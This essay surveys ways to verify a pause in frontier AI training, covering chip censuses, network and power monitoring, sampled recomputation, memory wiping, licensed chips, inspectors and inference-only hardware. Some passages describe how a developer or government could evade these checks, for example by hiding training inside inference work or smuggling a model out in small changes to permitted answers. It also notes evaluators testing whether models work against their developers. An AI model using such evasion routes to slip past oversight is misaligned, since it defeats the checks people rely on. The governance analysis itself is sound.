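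In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, which covered other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI itself would decide when it was confident enough, so outsiders had no event to watch for. By early December, the latest frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. Its release suggests that training had resumed but doesn't show when, since OpenAI might have done most of the work before the pause.

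During these pauses, the public had little evidence beyond the companies' announcements and what employees chose to reveal. Evaluators inside the companies could find out more. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the organisations may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

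Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this arrangement is welcome but falls short of employee-level access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

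Apollo's task is to assess whether models might work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, not to confirm that a pause is in force. An evaluator that saw every checkpoint could notice one that OpenAI created during a pause, but it would still need a way to know that OpenAI had shown it all of them.

### Why the source code settles so little

A developer could publish all its training code and leave it unchanged throughout a pause. Readers would learn how it trains models but not whether it is training one now. To check the pause, they would need to know what work the developer's large stock of chips is doing.

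A pause is a safety property, since a single forbidden training run breaks it. A breach could therefore leave evidence, but that evidence would be inside machines the developer controls. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

The parties also have to agree on which work should stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. Training produces a model, post-training modifies it, and inference uses it to answer questions or carry out tasks. If a dangerous model already exists, stopping new training does not prevent anyone from using it.

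### Counting and locating chips

A verifier first needs a list of the chips that could train a large model. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that these chips leave long paper trails because companies record their manufacture and sale and claim tax deductions for them. New chips are easier to count than old ones because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German supplier.

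A census of chips can be nearly complete and still miss enough to matter. If the world has 10 million chips suitable for training and the census finds 99% of them, it misses 100,000. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. The missing chips would be more dangerous if one government had them all than if thousands of owners had a few each.

A trusted server can check where a listed chip is by sending it a random number and timing its signed reply. As with timed memory checks, the delay limits how far away the signer can be, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that whatever signed it is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could reveal that someone had moved a chip to another continent, but not to the next building. The check works only if nobody has extracted the chip's signing key.

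### Power and network traffic

Electricity use can reveal a large data centre. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, then 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. A power meter can confirm that a site has shut down. It is much less useful at a site that is still allowed to run inference, because busy inference sites also use a lot of power. Training often makes power use rise and fall as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, but an evader could hide this pattern by running other work.

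Network measurements are more informative. In ordinary training, chips repeatedly exchange updates about as large as the model itself. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, an update is 2 terabytes. Sending it takes 40 seconds at 400 billion bits per second and nearly four and a half hours at one billion. A link at the slower speed can still carry about 31 million tokens (short pieces of text) per second at four bytes each. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into small groups of chips with slow connections between them, which would hamper training much more than inference.

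Developers can partly get around such limits by exchanging less data. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) describes Covenant 72B, a model with 72 billion weights that about 20 separate participants trained together, using eight chips each. Clark thinks people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024, so about 160 scattered chips were enough to produce a model two or three years out of date. Astra's training used more than 600 times as many chips.

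### Recomputing a sample of the work

A verifier can also require the developer to declare its work and then check some of it. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for this that does not require either side to trust the other's AI chips. In simplified form:

1. Devices on the network cables record what enters and leaves each group of chips.
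2. The developer commits to these records, so it cannot change them later.
3. The verifier picks some of the records at random.
4. A separate computer with no outside connection reruns the work with the declared model and compares the results.
5. Only the verdict leaves the room, which protects the developer's secrets and its customers' data.

Suppose 1% of a developer's records are false because the chips were training a new model. If the verifier checks 500 random records, the chance that it misses every false one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If only one record in 10,000 is false, that chance rises to 95%. But a large training run takes months. At 500 checks a day for 120 days, the verifier checks 60,000 records, and the chance falls to about 0.25%.

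Checking so many records can also produce false alarms. If an honest record fails one time in a thousand, 60,000 checks will produce about 60 false alarms. The same model can give slightly different results on different chips, so the comparison has to allow for these differences. In tests, *TOPLOC*, a method for doing this, detected every change to the model, the input or the numerical precision, and never raised a false alarm. It stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so the records for a trillion tokens would take up only about 8 terabytes.

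TOPLOC may still make errors outside the laboratory, despite its perfect score. Companies that run another developer's model often introduce bugs. When Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared other companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model with the original, some were only 61–72% similar in how they used tools. An inspector who found such a difference would have to decide whether it came from a bug or a breach of the pause.

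Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the separate computer, but they are still too slow. For a model with a billion weights, producing a proof for one query can take hundreds of seconds. MIRI treats them as a fallback in case the technology matures.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which discusses the same design, warns against checking only totals, such as the share of computing power used for training, because a developer could report a correct total and still be training a forbidden model.

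### Work that leaves no declared record

Chips could secretly train a model while also answering customers' questions. To make use of the result, the developer would have to keep it in memory or get it out, perhaps hidden in small changes to permitted answers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests two countermeasures, either of which would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

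- Inspectors wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, before a partly trained model can leave.
- They recompute enough of the output to leave less than 0.01% of it for hidden messages.

Even the second limit leaves some room for cheating. If a data centre produced a trillion tokens a day, 0.01% of them would be 100 million. That could be useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at tasks, but it is far less than a frontier developer would normally use.

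Memory wiping is far from ready. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, proving that a rack of servers had erased its memory took about 24 hours, and more than 100 terabytes apparently remained unwiped. Much of that was probably in storage drives, and one proposed remedy is to keep them out of the racks. The process would also have to be nearly 300 times as fast to wipe memory every five minutes.

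*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that developers would need at least a year to work around these measures, unless AI greatly sped up their research. It adds that putting the measures in place might take about a year, which would give governments time to develop better ones. These are guesses, and the second countermeasure requires much more precise recomputation than is needed just to catch large-scale training.

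### Chips that need permission to run

Some processors, like the trading firm's server in the earlier example, can already attest to the software they have loaded. The Oxford initiative says recent Nvidia chips can do this on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive. For highly sensitive work, it expects data centres to need major investment in security. The physical attacks of 2025 are a particular concern because the government or company that owns the chips is also the party most likely to cheat.

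*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission, much like a trading program with a lease:

1. A security circuit in the chip generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The licensing authority signs that number if the chip may continue to run.
3. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built permanently into the chip.
4. If the signature is valid, the circuit lets its part of the chip work until the licence expires.

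The design puts about a thousand of these circuits on each chip, so disabling one would not free the rest. If each circuit needs two licences a day, a million chips would need 2 billion a day, or 3.65 trillion over five years. Even then, the chance that a new random number matches an old one would be only about 1 in 10^26, so an evader could not realistically wait for a repeat and reuse an old licence.

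Requiring a licence can stop a chip, but it does not show what the chip did while the licence was valid. The circuits that check licences cannot be added to existing chips. Whoever holds the signing key could also switch off another country's AI systems during a dispute. The United States and China would probably both have to sign each licence, in which case either could stop the other's chips by refusing.

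### Inspectors and whistleblowers

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments do not need to wait for new technology. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. An inspector could learn more from a message about a failed training run than from the training code.

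On-site inspection seems reasonable for large companies, where a secret training run would affect many people's work. But the inspectors would also see trade secrets and perhaps military projects, which a government may refuse to show a rival. They could inspect undeclared sites only if the treaty let them demand access to suspicious places. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes such a right, but no country has ever used it.

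Whistleblowers might expose a hidden site. Suppose 500 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is below 1%. If each person's chance is only 0.01%, because the government threatens their families or most of them approve of the project, the chance that nobody reports it is about 95%.

Several methods together can detect cheating much more reliably than any one alone. If chip records, network monitoring and informants each caught a cheat 60% of the time, and failed independently, an evader would escape all three 6.4% of the time. But their failures may be linked, since a government that controlled every building and could intimidate every employee might defeat all three.

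### Three kinds of pause

The simplest pause is to switch off the large data centres. Another would let them run existing models but not train new ones, and a third would allow training within limits that inspectors can check.

| Kind of pause | What the verifier has to show | What can continue | State of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres off | No large site is running | Almost nothing | Inspectors, power meters and satellites exist |
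| Inference only | The chips are using permitted models and doing little else | Use of existing models | Partial tests and designs |
| Limited training | Every training run stays within the agreed limits | Existing models and some new training | Least developed |

In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who describes himself as a non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready, so a treaty today would probably mean shutting data centres. Better tools would let them reopen. The research is active but at an early stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs and other ways to check AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

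An inference-only rule could also start as a domestic measure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. It presents this as a stopgap until the government has measures that would allow training to resume.

The third kind of pause requires a limit low enough to give the other parties time to react if someone breaks the agreement. The closer the permitted models are to being dangerous, the less time a cheat needs to build a dangerous one. *AI breakout time* argues that AI already speeds up the development of its successors, so the last steps towards a dangerous model will take less time than earlier ones.

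### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Fithian and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, were among them. Under their plan:

1. Governments halt production of chips that can train frontier models.
2. Manufacturers make inference-only chips instead, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training.
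3. Governments register the old chips and check that nobody uses them for forbidden training.
4. As inference-only chips become available, the old ones go out of use.

The plan does not depend on catching everyone. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article that Mint published in English, Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect, but say that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. An evader would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else.

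Fithian told Nautilus that Astra itself probably took four to six months to train. If OpenAI used 100,000 chips for five months, the training took 500,000 chip-months. An evader with 1,000 chips would need more than 41 years to match it with the same methods.

The argument weakens if the methods improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, after five years it would take 1/243 as much computing power, and the evader could match Astra in about two months. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient algorithms could make cheating easier to hide, and that the length of a sustainable pause depends on how fast algorithms improve. Progress might slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. A treaty might also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses this option, but says that studies of verification could help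 evaders too.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for switching off AI or checking a treaty. *Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post about that paper, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which nobody can enforce it. That seems right, and how much the breakdown point matters depends on what an evader could achieve below it. An evader might start with the weights of an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Reinforcement learning on a stolen copy could require far fewer chips than Fithian's estimate, even if the evader achieved less with it.

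### Whether a chip can be inference-only

Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict operations that training needs. This may be hard on a flexible chip, because both training and inference consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers. Someone with enough time might find a slow way to train on the chip. The designers would need to show that every such method was too slow, including those nobody had tried when the chip was made.

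A chip with a model's weights permanently built in is a stronger barrier, because it cannot run a newly trained model. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one such chip, the HC1 from the Canadian company Taalas, which contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as a leading Nvidia chip, but nobody had published an independent test.

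Even the HC1 leaves a small gap, because its rewritable memory can hold adapters, which are small sets of additional numbers that change how the model behaves. Somebody could train an adapter on a hidden stock of ordinary chips and run it on the HC1. Inspectors could require a signature on every adapter, or manufacturers could remove support for adapters, though removing it would make the chip less useful to customers.

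AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, which makes model-specific AI chips, but analysts told Network World (*AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*) that few customers want a chip they may have to replace whenever a better model appears. A pause on new frontier models would keep such chips current for longer. It could also turn the companies whose models were already approved into protected monopolies, a danger that Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge.

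### Relying on inference alone

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into checking inference, though she does not reject the approach. She contrasts it with training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of calculations. Training verification is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

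There are good reasons to share her caution. An inference-only pause could become hard to maintain if a permitted model turned out to have a security flaw that only further training could fix. Safety researchers also need to train models to test ways of making them safer. If no method for checking training were ready, governments would have to either keep banning all of it or allow some without reliable checks.

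Inference can also help with later training. A permitted model could help researchers find a more efficient training algorithm, which would help an evader with few chips. Reinforcement learning uses inference to generate the model's attempts at a task, so inference chips could do much of the computation if they could run the model being trained. Fixing the weights on those chips would largely prevent this, but a general rule against "training" might not.

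Verification could start with inference because it is easier to check than training. A developer can freeze a permitted model, and the verifier can reproduce any answer from the model and a small amount of input. By one estimate, a million tokens would need about 2 megabytes of input, while a large training run would exceed such limits on data or computation by a factor of at least a million. Semafor reports on *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a temporary American-Chinese pause. Lui notes that the plan would verify inference first and training afterwards. That order makes sense if work on verifying training begins before the inference stage is complete.

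Eichengreen and colleagues suggest a more limited exception that would let scientists use training-capable chips for declared research at sites under international supervision. This would meet some of the need for safety research, but those sites would still need a way to check training.

### Hidden sites and political will

Fithian thinks that a secret project on the necessary scale would be very hard to hide from determined American and Chinese intelligence agencies. He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. These points are persuasive for a project as large as Astra's, but they are less reassuring about a smaller one that starts with stolen weights and better algorithms. Such a project could be dangerous without surpassing every permitted model if it removes safeguards or trains a model for one military purpose.

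Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed mainly over the number of inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They did not agree, and later that year they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. A treaty on AI could similarly cover only the largest training runs, but smaller runs could then continue, as underground tests did for decades.

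Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan. The proposal assumes that America and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a pause infeasible and undesirable in an essay of 30 November, and said that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) replies that making AI safe will probably take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, but would resume slowly if China was determined to race.

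ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind America, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American companies. It concludes that America could slow down on its own without necessarily losing its lead. It considers limits on research and delayed releases, so it offers less support for a complete halt lasting years.

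The American public is more favourable to slowing AI than the government is. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Those who said too fast might still not accept shutting data centres or losing access to newer models. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says that President Trump strongly opposes pacing AI development. After the November elections, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if all of them voted to override a veto, they would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

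Verification research could still affect those votes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that investing in verification now can widen political choices later. A politician who opposes a pause because China would cheat might reconsider if inspectors could show that it was not cheating. Changing Amodei's belief that a pause is undesirable would take a different kind of evidence.
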